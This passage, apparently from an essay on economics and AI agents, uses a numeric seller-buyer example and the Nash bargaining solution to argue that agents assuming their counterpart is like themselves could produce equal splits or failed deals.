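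Neither experiment involved dividing a sum, and firms that produce too much still sell their goods, whereas bargainers who demand too much lose the deal. But assuming that the other side is just like oneself could still matter in bargaining. In the earlier example, a seller who can get 2 elsewhere divides 10 with a buyer. If both agents assume that their positions are alike, they may settle on 5 each, although the Nash bargaining solution would give the seller 6. If the seller could instead get 6 elsewhere, a buyer's agent that still considered half a fair offer would insist on 5, the seller would refuse, and they would lose a deal that could have left both better off. If language model agents make this assumption when they bargain, it would make equal splits more likely when the two sides' positions are similar, and failed deals more likely when a large difference is hidden.
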